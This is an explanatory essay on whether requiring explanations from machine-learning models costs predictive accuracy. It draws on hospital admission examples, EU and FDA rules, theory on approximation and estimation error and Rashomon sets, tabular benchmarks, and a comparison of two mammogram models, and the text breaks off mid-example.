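# Does requiring explanations make AI models less accurate, or does it show that the problem was specified wrongly?

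## What is being required, and what counts as performance

A hospital wants to decide which emergency patients to admit using software that estimates each patient's risk of dying. It can choose between two products. One ranks patients a little more accurately, but nobody, including its developers, can follow how it turns a patient's record into a risk estimate. The other does slightly worse on the same test records, but a doctor can read the entire model on one page.

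In machine learning, a program works through past cases with known outcomes and adjusts its settings until its outputs closely match those outcomes. The resulting model may be a short scoring table or, with methods such as neural networks, millions or billions of numbers. An explanation requirement is a rule, legal or self-imposed, that an organisation may use a model only if it can tell people why the model gives its outputs. Critics say that such rules exclude the most accurate models. Defenders answer that explanations expose mistakes in how people set the problem up, and that correcting those mistakes leads to better decisions. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different requirements and different measures of performance in mind.

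### Three forms of the requirement

The strictest form is an interpretable-only rule, which allows only models whose own workings a person can read, such as a scoring table or a set of risk curves. Under this rule the hospital has to buy the readable product, and some patients will get different risk estimates than the unreadable product would have given them. Those estimates can be better or worse.

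*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three senses in which a model can be readable: a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, attach a meaning to each of its parts, or understand the procedure that trained it. Linear models, which add up weighted features, have a reputation for being readable, but with enough features they can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A weight that anyone can read may also mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has information on old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

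A post hoc rule is more permissive because it allows any model that comes with an explanation. A post hoc explanation is an account that a person or a second program produces after the fact for a model that people cannot read directly. It might highlight the parts of a scan that most affected the output, or bring up similar past cases. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), written for a working group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, recommends that regulators treat the explanation system as separate from the AI system. The AI system takes a patient's data, x, and returns a prediction, ŷ. The explanation system takes the same x and returns a simple rule with its own prediction, ỹ. The explanation is faithful for that patient if ỹ equals ŷ and the two still agree after small changes to x. Anyone with access to both systems can check this. Because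 the explanation system does not change ŷ, it cannot make the model's predictions better or worse.

That holds only if the rule requires nothing more than an accompanying explanation. Suppose a regulator demands faithful explanations in 95% of cases and bars every model that falls short. The rule now limits which models can be used, and it can change predictions much as a rule allowing only interpretable models does. Doshi-Velez and colleagues see an advantage in this kind of partial requirement, because a system could keep more complex logic for the few cases that need it.

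A written-reasons rule requires the system to write out its reasons as it answers. It matters mostly for language models, the programs behind chatbots, which generate text piece by piece, with each piece depending on all the text before it. If the reasoning text (the chain of thought) comes before the answer, the model computes the answer partly from that text, so requiring it can change the answer. Reasons written after a finished answer cannot change it and are a post hoc explanation.

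### Explanation, transparency and justification

Doshi-Velez and colleagues define an explanation as something that lets an observer tell how far a particular input determined or influenced the output. A patient whom the hospital sends home might want to know which factors counted most, whether a different blood pressure would have changed the result, or why the hospital admitted another patient with much the same symptoms. An answer to any one of these questions would qualify as an explanation.

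An explanation does not require transparency, meaning access to a system's inner workings. Courts obtain explanations from surgeons without tracing signals through their neurons. Similarly, an investigator who suspects that race affected a loan decision can resubmit the application with only the race changed and compare the outcomes, without seeing the lender's program or exposing its trade secrets. Transparency also does not guarantee an explanation, since a printout of a billion parameters would not help most readers understand a decision about their loan. The resubmission test requires an input that corresponds to the trait in question. A system that takes in pixels, or thousands of entries from a medical record, may have no field for race or frailty that an investigator could change, yet it may still infer such a trait from other data. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that designers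 have to collect sensitive information to show that their systems do not misuse it.

A justification gives grounds for thinking that a decision, or a whole system, is a good one. If fewer patients die after the hospital adopts its software, that record helps to justify the software without explaining any particular admission. The working group gives the example of an automatic landing system with fewer safety incidents than human pilots, and adds that such statistics cannot show who is to blame for a particular decision. Explanation without justification is just as common. A lender who establishes that its program turned down an applicant because of race has explained the decision but not justified it.

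### Predictive performance and decision performance

In this dispute, a model's "accuracy" usually means its predictive performance, or how well its outputs match recorded outcomes on data not used to train it. In medicine the most common measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

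| Patient | What happened | Risk, unreadable model | Risk, readable model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | died | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B | survived | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | died | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| D | survived | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| E | survived | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Two patients died and three survived, which makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one death and one survivor. The unreadable model puts A above all three survivors, and it puts C above D and E but below B. That is five correct pairs out of six, an AUC of 0.83. The readable model also gets A's three pairs right, but it puts C above E only, so it has four correct pairs and an AUC of 0.67. (A tie would count as half a pair. With so few patients, a single pair moves the AUC by 0.17; real test sets contain hundreds or thousands of patients and the gaps are finer.)

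Decision performance is how good the results are when people act on the outputs. If the hospital has two free beds and gives them to the patients with the highest scores, it admits A and B and sends C home whichever model it uses, so the difference in AUC doesn't affect any patient. With three beds, it admits A, B and C if it uses the unreadable model, but A, B and D if it uses the readable one. C is then sent home and may die if a bed would have saved them. What a hospital gives up by choosing the readable product therefore depends on how it uses the scores, and can't be determined from the AUC alone.

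The AUC also doesn't depend on the size of the scores, only on their order. If the unreadable model's scores were all halved, its AUC would still be 0.83. But a hospital that admits everyone with a score above 0.5 would now admit nobody, instead of admitting A and B.

Researchers can measure decision performance for the model alone, by following its ranking mechanically as above, or for a clinician who looks at the output and then decides, and the results can differ a good deal. Lipton points out that which cases a model gets right matters as well as how many. If its errors fall on cases that people would have judged correctly, there may always be an advantage in keeping a person in charge. A post hoc explanation doesn't change the model's predictions, but it can change what the clinician does with them, either by helping her catch an error or by making one look convincing. Doshi-Velez and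 colleagues warn that the person responsible may also reject a better recommendation for a worse one that is easier to defend in court. They add that explaining takes time, so a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients.

### Stated and intended objectives

Before a computer can optimise an aim such as "admit the people who need a bed", somebody has to translate it into data, a target to predict and a score to maximise. This literature calls that translation problem formalisation. For the hospital, the data might be five years of patient records, the target might be death within 30 days, and the score might be the AUC. The stated objective is the score on which the developers train and test the model. The intended objective is what the people who commissioned the model want from it, which here is presumably fewer avoidable deaths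 and fewer wasted beds.

Every step of the translation can lose something, and a formalisation that loses something important is incomplete. The records show how patients fared under the care they received, but the hospital wants to know how a new patient would fare without a bed, which is why one pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk. A target of death within 30 days does not count patients who survive with lasting damage. The AUC gives every wrongly ordered pair of patients the same weight. In Lipton's hiring example, an employer wants productive staff and an ethical, lawful process, but developers typically cannot optimise ethics or legality directly.

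Critics who say that explanation requirements reduce accuracy are generally talking about how well a model predicts the stated objective. Defenders tend to mean how well the resulting decisions serve the intended objective, so both groups could be right about the same hospital.

### The law as of October 2026

In Europe the leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, which interprets the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The Court held that people subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing have "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. Its press release,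 *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. The EU's AI Act adds a right against whoever uses the system. Under the AI Act Service Desk's text of *Article 86*, a person adversely affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the decision's main elements, if the system is one of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III. Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, which this summer's amending law did not move, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes. But that law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. According to a Council of the European Union working paper on the draft, no system counts as high-risk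 until those rules apply, so the right is formally in force but for now has nothing to apply to. In the United States, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance of 29 January, describes which software for clinicians is not regulated as a medical device. One of four conditions is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet that condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review.

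None of these rules requires the hospital to buy the readable product. The European ones are closest to a post hoc rule, but they also require the account to describe what the system really did. The Austrian case shows why that matters. According to the Vienna court that referred it, the credit agency gave the woman information showing that she had very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had classed her as unable to pay €10 a month. AI that counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, comes under the Act's Annex I. Article 86 does not mention that annex, so much hospital software may stay outside its right to an explanation even after 2027. The American condition is less strict about explaining individual decisions. The FDA recommends a plain-language summary of the method, the data and the validation studies, along with relevant information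 about the patient, and much of that is justification in the Berkman Klein group's terms. Software that fails the condition stays legal, but the FDA can then regulate it as a device.

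## The argument that explanations cost accuracy

An explanation requirement lowers accuracy if it keeps developers from using a better model that they would otherwise have used. Critics seldom spell out the whole argument, but it needs five premises:

1. The requirement restricts developers to a set I of interpretable models, which lies inside the set H of all the models they could otherwise use.
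2. The lowest error reachable in I cannot be below the lowest error reachable in H.
3. On some important problems, no model in I comes close to the best model in H.
4. Developers have enough data and computing power to find one of those better models in H.
5. More accurate predictions lead to better decisions.

If all five hold, the requirement makes decisions worse on those problems.

The second premise is true because I is a subset of H. If the best interpretable model is wrong about 8% of new patients, the best model in H is wrong about 8% or fewer, because H includes that interpretable model. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) start from this inequality in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They assume only that someone can sort the models in H into interpretable and uninterpretable ones without looking at the training data. They leave interpretability undefined,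 since it depends on the task and the audience. The inequality therefore holds whether I contains scoring tables, short decision trees or anything else.

The first premise holds for a rule that allows only interpretable models, but it often fails for a rule that accepts post hoc explanations. Even the second kind of rule can restrict developers indirectly. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) gives the example of requiring a reliable margin of error with each prediction. Developers may then choose a linear model, because the theory for calculating such margins is firmer for linear models than for neural networks.

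### A disease with two symptoms

How much the restriction lowers accuracy depends on which models count as interpretable. A hypothetical disease has two possible symptoms, which divide patients into four equally common groups. The chance of disease is 90% for patients with exactly one symptom and 10% for everyone else. The table compares two readable rules.

| Symptoms | Chance of disease | Weighted sum predicts | Right | With a pair term | Right |
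| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 10% | no disease | 90% | no disease | 90% |
| First only | 90% | disease | 90% | disease | 90% |
| Second only | 90% | disease | 90% | disease | 90% |
| Both | 10% | disease | 10% | no disease | 90% |
| All patients | 50% | | 70% | | 90% |

A weighted-sum rule gives points for each symptom and predicts disease if the total passes a threshold. If either symptom alone is enough to pass it, both together pass it too, so the rule is wrong about most patients with both. Other weights only move the errors to another group, and no such rule gets more than 70% right. An additive model (GAM), which replaces each weight with a curve, does no better here, because the curve for a yes/no symptom has only two points. A GA2M adds readable terms for pairs of features to an additive model. Here the added term is a two-by-two table, and the model that includes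 it gets 90% right. No model can do better, because the remaining 10% is chance.

A regulator who accepts only weighted sums therefore costs this hospital 20 percentage points. One who also accepts a two-by-two table costs it nothing.

### What limited data change

The example assumes that developers know the true chances, but in practice they have to estimate them from past patients. Dziugaite and colleagues split a model's error into two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the set the developers are searching. The estimation error is the extra error of the model they choose, which arises because they have only a limited sample to choose by. Moving from H to I can't reduce the approximation error, but it can reduce the estimation error, since a smaller set contains fewer models that fit the sample by luck.

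To see how large that effect can be, suppose the hospital records ten yes/no symptoms, of which only two matter, and nobody knows which two. Ten symptoms make 1,024 combinations, which we assume are equally common. An unrestricted model might be a table with one entry per combination. Each entry is the majority outcome among past patients with that combination, or the result of a coin toss if there is no majority. The readable alternative is a two-by-two table for the pair of symptoms, out of 45 possible pairs, that predicts best.

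With 1,000 past patients, the large table has on average about one patient per entry, and more than a third of its entries have none. It gets about 70% of new patients right. The small table has about 250 patients per entry and gets 90% right. Both tables could express the best possible rule, so both have an approximation error of 10%. The large table's other 20 points of error are estimation error, which disappears with enough patients.

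| What the regulator accepts | Past patients | Best readable model | Large table | Effect of the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sums | 100,000 | 70% | 90% | 20 points lost |
| Two-symptom tables | 100,000 | 90% | 90% | none |
| Two-symptom tables | 1,000 | 90% | 70% | 20 points gained |

Dziugaite and colleagues reach the same three possibilities in general terms. They use the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of models is: the largest number of cases for which the set contains a model to fit each possible pattern of outcomes. The large table has a VC dimension of 1,024, one for each entry. For the small tables it is at most 9, because ten cases have 1,024 possible patterns, each needing a different table, and there are at most 45 × 16 = 720 small tables. With m training cases, the estimation error is at most of the order of √(VC dimension / m). If m is far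 larger than the VC dimension of H, the estimation error is already small and a restriction can't reduce it much, so any rise in approximation error is a real loss of accuracy. With fewer cases, the restriction may lower accuracy, leave it unchanged or improve it, depending on which of the two errors changes more.

Flexible sets do better than this formula suggests when nearly perfect prediction is possible. If the best model in H makes almost no mistakes, the estimation error can shrink in proportion to VC dimension / m, without the square root. For example, an unrestricted set with a VC dimension of 100 might contain such a model, while the best model in a readable set with a VC dimension of 10 still makes a fair number of mistakes. With 10,000 cases, and ignoring constants, the bound is 100/10,000 = 1% for the unrestricted set and √(10/10,000), or about 3%, for the readable one. The readable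 set then has no advantage on either part of the error.

Critics also have a good reply to the case in which the rule gains 20 points. Developers who may use any model can try the small tables too, compare the results on patients they held back from training, and keep whichever does better. They would also have better unrestricted methods than a giant table. The gain came from using simple models, so requiring them helps only if developers would not otherwise have tried them.

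Restricting the models can also make it harder to find an accurate one. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule that predicts disease if a patient meets every condition on at least one of three lists. Even if a perfect rule of this form exists, no efficient procedure is guaranteed to find one unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Developers can feasibly find a longer formula that makes the same predictions, made of three-way "or" statements that must all hold. But with 20 symptoms there can be up to 64,000 such statements, so hardly anyone could read the result.

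### Costs in decisions and in fairness

The last premise, that more accurate predictions lead to better decisions, is an assumption about the people and institutions around the model. Fazelpour finds that much of the philosophical debate relies on it, including the ethicist Alex John London's case for putting accuracy first in medicine. Fazelpour objects that a less accurate model can lead to more accurate decisions, depending on how people use it.

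Even under a post hoc rule, accuracy can also suffer because the person in charge may prefer a worse decision that is easier to defend. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that an explanation requirement can make the system discard the best solution if nobody can reduce it to factors that people understand. They suggest that if a system makes fewer errors overall without explanations, it might be enough to monitor it to check that its errors do not target protected groups and that they even out for each individual.

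Explaining also takes time that doctors could spend on patients. For this reason, the medical profession requires new graduates to explain their decisions to senior colleagues but exempts experienced doctors, who make fewer mistakes and whose time is worth more. For software, the cost comes mostly at the design stage, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues expect a blanket requirement to explain to burden small companies most.

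Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplifying a model can make it less fair, although many people support interpretable models because they expect them to be fairer. They imagine an institution that ranks applicants by their true merit, which depends on their features but not on their group. Members of a disadvantaged group are less likely than members of an advantaged group to have the features that go with high merit. A simple model, in their sense, sorts applicants into cells by some features and ignores the rest, as a short decision tree does, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score. They prove that for every such model there is a more complex one that does at least as well at every admission rate, and strictly better at some rate, on both the average merit of the people admitted and the share of them who come from the disadvantaged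 group.

They illustrate the idea with a college that stops reading essays. As an invented example, suppose that 100 applicants have identical grades, 50 from group A and 50 from group D. Thirty applicants from A and ten from D wrote strong essays. Applicants with strong essays have a merit of 8, and the rest have a merit of 4. Without the essays, all 100 applicants fall into one cell with an average merit of 5.6. If the college picks out the ten strong writers from group D and ranks them first, the average merit of the first ten people admitted rises from 5.6 to 8, and group D's share of those places rises from about half to all of them.

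Their second result is that ignoring the essays gives the college an incentive to favor group A. A applicants average 6.4 and D applicants 4.8. If the college wants the best students and knows each applicant's group but ignores the essays, it has a reason to rank every A applicant above every D applicant, including the ten D applicants who wrote strong essays. If it read the essays, knowing the group would add no information about merit.

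The proof supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. The improved model isn't necessarily the most accurate one. In the example, a college that read every essay and admitted the 40 strong writers would take 30 from A and 10 from D, and D's share would fall from a half to a quarter. To do better on both measures, the college has to treat the two groups differently, which the law may forbid. The proof also assumes that true merit is known, so it leaves out estimation error, the part of the error that simple models can reduce. It covers models that drop features or sort people by a decision tree. A set of risk curves that uses every feature does not generally sort people into such cells, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that other definitions of simplicity may give different results.

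### Whether the accurate model has to be unreadable

The most disputed premise is that no interpretable model comes close to the best model on important problems. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman, who invented the random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". He called this conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. DARPA, the US defence research agency, later published a widely copied chart in which the types of model that perform better are less explainable.

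In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth. She points out that the DARPA chart was not made from data and that its axes have no units. She limits her own claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of patients' ages, diagnoses and test results. On such data, she writes, there is often no significant difference between complex models and much simpler ones once developers have prepared the data well. She allows that some field might need a model nobody can read, but says she had not found one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

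She also objects that the chart treats the data as fixed. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, her team worked with dispatchers' typed trouble tickets and cable records that went back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Rudin (2025) recalls in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that her team could show the power company a readable model, and the engineers' comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem. She reports that this improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm had. One project, described by a participant, can't show how common this is. Once the data were corrected, the team was also free to fit a complex model to them, but it found that the most accurate models were still sparse ones, which use only a few features.

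Developers can try simple models without a rule requiring explanations, but Rudin thinks many don't, because they believe in the trade-off, have trained mainly in deep learning and use software with little support for interpretable methods.

Good simple models might be common, according to a mathematical argument about the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that predict almost as well as the best one on a given problem. Fazelpour writes that interpretability reduces accuracy only if this set contains no interpretable model. A larger set seems more likely to contain one.

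Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, calculate the chances for an idealised case. Suppose that H contains 100,000 models, that 1% of them are nearly as good as the best, and that the simple models are a random selection from H. With 526 simple models, the chance that none is nearly as good as the best is 0.99^526, or about 0.5%. If only 0.1% of H is that good, it takes 5,156 simple models to bring the chance down to the same level.

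Real interpretable models are not a random selection, and the three call this example artificial. A more realistic version of their argument assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it, and that a small change in a model's outputs causes only a small change in its measured error. If both hold, a large enough Rashomon set must include a simple model. Developers can't check directly whether a simple model is nearly as good as the best one on new cases, because they haven't seen those cases. They can look for indirect signs, above all whether several very different methods reach about the same accuracy. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, reported such a sign in his reply to Breiman. All his models with between 27 and 36 characteristics did equally well on test data, and his readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network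 with 2,000 connection weights.

According to Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, large Rashomon sets are common because many outcomes are partly random. Whether someone falls ill within a year, for example, depends on much that no record contains. Their explanation has four steps:

1. Randomness makes a model's errors more variable. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and for one that is wrong 30% of the time it is 0.21.
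2. With more variable errors, performance on the training data becomes a poorer guide to performance on new cases.
3. Analysts notice the gap when they test on held-back data, so they switch to a simpler set of models.
4. In a simpler set, a larger fraction of the models come close to the best one, and some of these may be simpler still.

The team confirmed the last step on 19 datasets, using decision trees and linear models. They also randomly flipped up to a quarter of the recorded outcomes in 12 datasets and found that the number of nearly optimal trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between randomness and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments of this kind. In their classification results, each prediction counts as simply right or wrong. They note that under some other scoring methods, a single misclassified outlier could leave the Rashomon set small.

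Randomness alone does not guarantee that a simple model will be accurate enough. The disease with two symptoms is partly random and both of its features are meaningful, yet weighted sums are 20 percentage points less accurate than the best rule. Of the 16 possible prediction rules for two yes/no symptoms, one gets 90% right and the next best get 70%. The Rashomon set therefore contains a single rule, which no weighted sum can express. The example does not meet the condition that every complex model has a simple one close to it.

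Rudin states this condition too, and she uses it to explain why Breiman saw a trade-off where she does not. He seems to have meant linear models and the decision trees produced by CART, his own 1984 program, when he referred to simple models. She also includes additive models and optimised trees, anything that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. CART builds a tree one question at a time and does not search for the best tree overall. For the two-symptom disease, asking about either symptom alone leaves both halves of the patients with a 50% chance of disease, so a program that judges each question by its immediate benefit may stop before the second question, although a tree that asks both gets 90% right. A search over whole trees would find that tree, and Rudin says such searches now take seconds or minutes even for large datasets.

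The argument is weakest where outcomes are hardly random. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate both computer vision and language processing. Images also lack meaningful features, since nobody can learn anything about a patient from a single pixel. Rudin maintains that developers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy, but concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images. In medicine, predicting death from a table of age, diagnoses and blood tests fits her conditions well. Predicting it from a chest X-ray combines a partly random outcome with features that mean nothing individually, so the argument gives much less reason to expect an interpretable model to be as accurate as a complex one.

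## How large the measured loss of accuracy is

Researchers can test whether interpretable models come close to the best unrestricted ones by fitting both to the same past cases and scoring both on the same held-back cases. On tables of patient or customer data, the interpretable model is usually about as accurate or somewhat less accurate. Close comparisons are harder to find for medical images, but in a careful one from breast screening, the interpretable model was clearly less accurate.

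### Tables of patients and customers

In early work, the statistician David Hand found that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of far more complex ones on a widely used collection of test data, as *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recounts. Hand measured predictive power as the improvement over always guessing the most common outcome. If that guess is wrong in 30% of cases and the best model is wrong in 10%, a simple model with 90% of the improvement is wrong in 12%.

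At Fair Isaac, Bruce Hoadley tried hard to improve on the readable scorecard that narrowly beat his colleague's neural network. He suspected that some characteristics mattered more for some customers than for others, so he added small adjustments for overlapping groups. None of them improved the result on test data. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception. Rudin considers it the norm and cites later experiments on newer credit data that also found no loss of accuracy. She adds that the scorecard may have won because it was easier to troubleshoot. However, the Fair Isaac comparison involved one firm's expert working on data he knew well and a neural network built before 2001.

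*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models* (Christodoulou et al., 2019) covers 282 comparisons from 71 studies. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum into a probability. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.03 either way for a model with an AUC of 0.75. In the other 137, machine learning did better, by enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81, which suggests that weak study methods produced much of its apparent advantage. The review also counted decision trees as machine learning, although people can read a small tree, so it is more a comparison of older and newer methods than of readable and unreadable models.

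Interpretable methods have improved since then. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs to find good settings for every model, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on such data. This means that a model doesn't have to be unreadable to be accurate, although unreadable models may still be more accurate on some of the datasets.

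The choice among interpretable models matters too. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested nine interpretable methods on 137 tables with a quantity to predict, and seven on 79 tables with a yes/no outcome. Their results show how much accuracy a hospital might lose by picking the wrong readable format, but not how much it would lose by requiring a readable one, because they tested no unreadable models. For quantities, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) came first and plain linear models finished near the bottom. An EBM is a GA2M that builds its curves and pair terms from many small decision trees. For yes/no outcomes, the EBM had a slight lead, one old method did badly, and the rest overlapped too much to give a stable ranking. Many hospital risk scores predict a yes/no outcome such as death, so a plain weighted sum may often lose little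 accuracy there.

Billa and colleagues found that optimised decision trees predicted about as well as ordinary ones, though slightly worse. This goes against Rudin's view that optimised trees predict much better. The optimised trees were much smaller, and so easier to read, but took roughly a hundred times as long to fit.

### Explainable boosting machines against the leaders

TabArena, a continually updated public benchmark, compares EBMs with unrestricted models on 51 tables. It rates methods with Elo, the chess rating system, and sets a random forest with default settings at 1000 points. A method rated 400 points above another should win ten comparisons for every one it loses.

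On the leaderboard in *TabArena* (Erickson et al., 2025), the EBM scored 1292 points and LightGBM scored 1532, both with tuned settings and several versions averaged together. LightGBM is a boosted-tree program, which adds up hundreds of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The 240-point difference implies that the EBM would beat LightGBM on about one table in five. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read than an average of several, scored 1236.

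Elo depends on how often a method wins, regardless of the margin. A method that lost every comparison by 0.001 in AUC would have a very low rating, though few hospitals would care about the difference. The leaderboard therefore also lists "improvability", the average percentage by which the best method on each table reduces a given method's error. It was 14.4% for the EBM and 8.3% for LightGBM.

For yes/no outcomes, TabArena's error is 1 minus the AUC. Suppose an EBM has an AUC of 0.80 on some table and the averages hold there exactly. Its error is 0.200, so the best method's error is 0.200 × 0.856 = 0.171, which is an AUC of 0.83. LightGBM's error is 0.171 / 0.917 = 0.187, which is an AUC of 0.81. The EBM's AUC is therefore a little over 0.01 below LightGBM's and about 0.03 below the best method's. Nobody knows in advance which method will be best, so the 0.03 difference overstates the gain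 a developer could count on.

Unrestricted methods have extended their lead since 2025. Versions of TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, are now near the top of the leaderboard. TabPFN takes a hospital's past cases as input and predicts new ones without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists version 3.5 at 1866 points, whereas TabPFNv2 had 1414 on the 2025 leaderboard. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts 99 entries, and the neural network it introduces ranks only eleventh, with 1676 points. Elo ratings depend on which methods are compared, so points from different years are not strictly comparable. If they were, the 574-point gap between the 2025 EBM and TabPFN-3.5 would imply that the EBM wins on fewer than one table in 25.

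Rudin wrote in 2025 that neural networks had brought almost no improvement on many problems with partly random outcomes. That is hard to reconcile with these rankings, unless hardly any of TabArena's tables have such outcomes. She also complained that published gains in accuracy were often tiny, and that some came from preparing the data differently for different methods or repeating runs until the desired result appeared. TabArena uses the same procedure for all methods, which guards against much of that.

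The loss also varies between tables, which the averages don't show. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy where the outcome depends mostly on several features in combination, and they remain competitive with neural networks particularly on small tables. An EBM has terms only for single features and pairs, so it can exactly represent the two-symptom disease from the previous section but not one that depends on three symptoms in combination.

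### Two models that read mammograms

To measure how much accuracy an image model loses by being interpretable, researchers need two models that differ in little else. Mirai is a neural network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years from the four standard X-ray views. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, including Rudin, investigated how it works in *AsymMirai* (2024). When they gave Mirai mirror images, so that the left and right breasts looked identical, it rated every examination low-risk, even those with lesions that needed attention. They concluded that Mirai relies on differences between the two breasts.

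They then built a simpler model, AsymMirai, around that idea. It uses the same type of network as Mirai to process the images, but replaces Mirai's complicated later stages with a direct comparison. In each pair of views, it finds the place where left and right differ most, then averages the two differences into a risk score. A radiologist can see a box around the tissue that produced the score, but not how the network turns pixels into features, so the model is only partly interpretable.

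On screening mammograms from patients at Emory University in Atlanta, AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79 for cancer within one year, against 0.84 for Mirai. The figures were 0.68 and 0.72 at three years, and 0.66 and 0.71 at five. The paper's summary calls the performance similar, but the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002 at one year, and less than 0.001 at three and five). AsymMirai had the advantage of training on other patients from the same Emory collection, while Mirai was developed elsewhere. But Mirai had the advantage of giving a separate estimate for each year, while AsymMirai uses one score for all five.

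| Comparison | Data | Interpretable model | Unrestricted model | Result (interpretable first) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoadley, in Rudin | Credit records | Scorecard | Neural network with 2,000 weights | Scorecard slightly better |
| Christodoulou and colleagues | 145 clinical comparisons with low risk of bias | Logistic regression | Various | Average AUC difference of 0 |
| Kruschel and colleagues | 20 tables | Seven additive models | Seven common models | No strict trade-off |
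| Erickson and colleagues | TabArena, 2025 | EBM | LightGBM | Elo 1292 and 1532; improvability 14.4% and 8.3% |
| Donnelly and colleagues | Mammograms, 1-year risk, 16,314 patients | AsymMirai | Mirai | AUC 0.79 and 0.84 |
| Donnelly and colleagues | Mammograms, 5-year risk, 5,419 patients | AsymMirai | Mirai | AUC 0.66 and 0.71 |

Other choices can change the AUC just as much. An earlier evaluation of Mirai at Emory had included diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order when they already suspect a problem. When Donnelly and colleagues removed them, Mirai's five-year AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.71, as large a drop as the one from Mirai to AsymMirai. Testing on a new population can have a bigger effect. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* cites scores of 0.76 to 0.81 for Mirai on American, Swedish and Taiwanese test sets, using the C-index, a measure similar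 to the AUC for outcomes that occur over time. In Mexican women the C-index was 0.63, according to *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*. It was 0.63 on one make of mammography machine and 0.55 on another, though the margins of error were wide. A hospital choosing between Mirai and AsymMirai would do well to test both on its own patients and machines.

The box on the image can help a radiologist see why AsymMirai made an error. Donnelly and colleagues show this with three women without cancer whose risk AsymMirai rated too high. The causes were an implant left out of one view, poor positioning, and harmless calcium deposits. Mirai correctly rated the first woman low-risk, but it placed the other two in the 84th and 95th percentiles of risk, and its output doesn't show what went wrong. Three examples are too few to establish how many errors radiologists would catch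 using the box.

AsymMirai also reached a three-year AUC of 0.92 among 183 patients for whom it highlighted the same tissue year after year. The researchers picked out this small group after the fact, so the result needs confirmation.

*Mammo-FM* (2025) describes newer versions of Mirai and AsymMirai, built on a stronger image network trained on mammograms together with radiologists' reports. Both versions were trained partly to reproduce the original Mirai's risk scores, so any flaw in those scores could carry over to both.

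### The gap in patients

Suppose 10,000 people attend a screening and 100 of them have the disease. The unreadable model has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100 and misses 10. The readable model has a sensitivity of 87%, so it misses 13, three more than the unreadable model. Both have a specificity of 90%, so each clears 90% of the 9,900 healthy people and wrongly flags the other 990.

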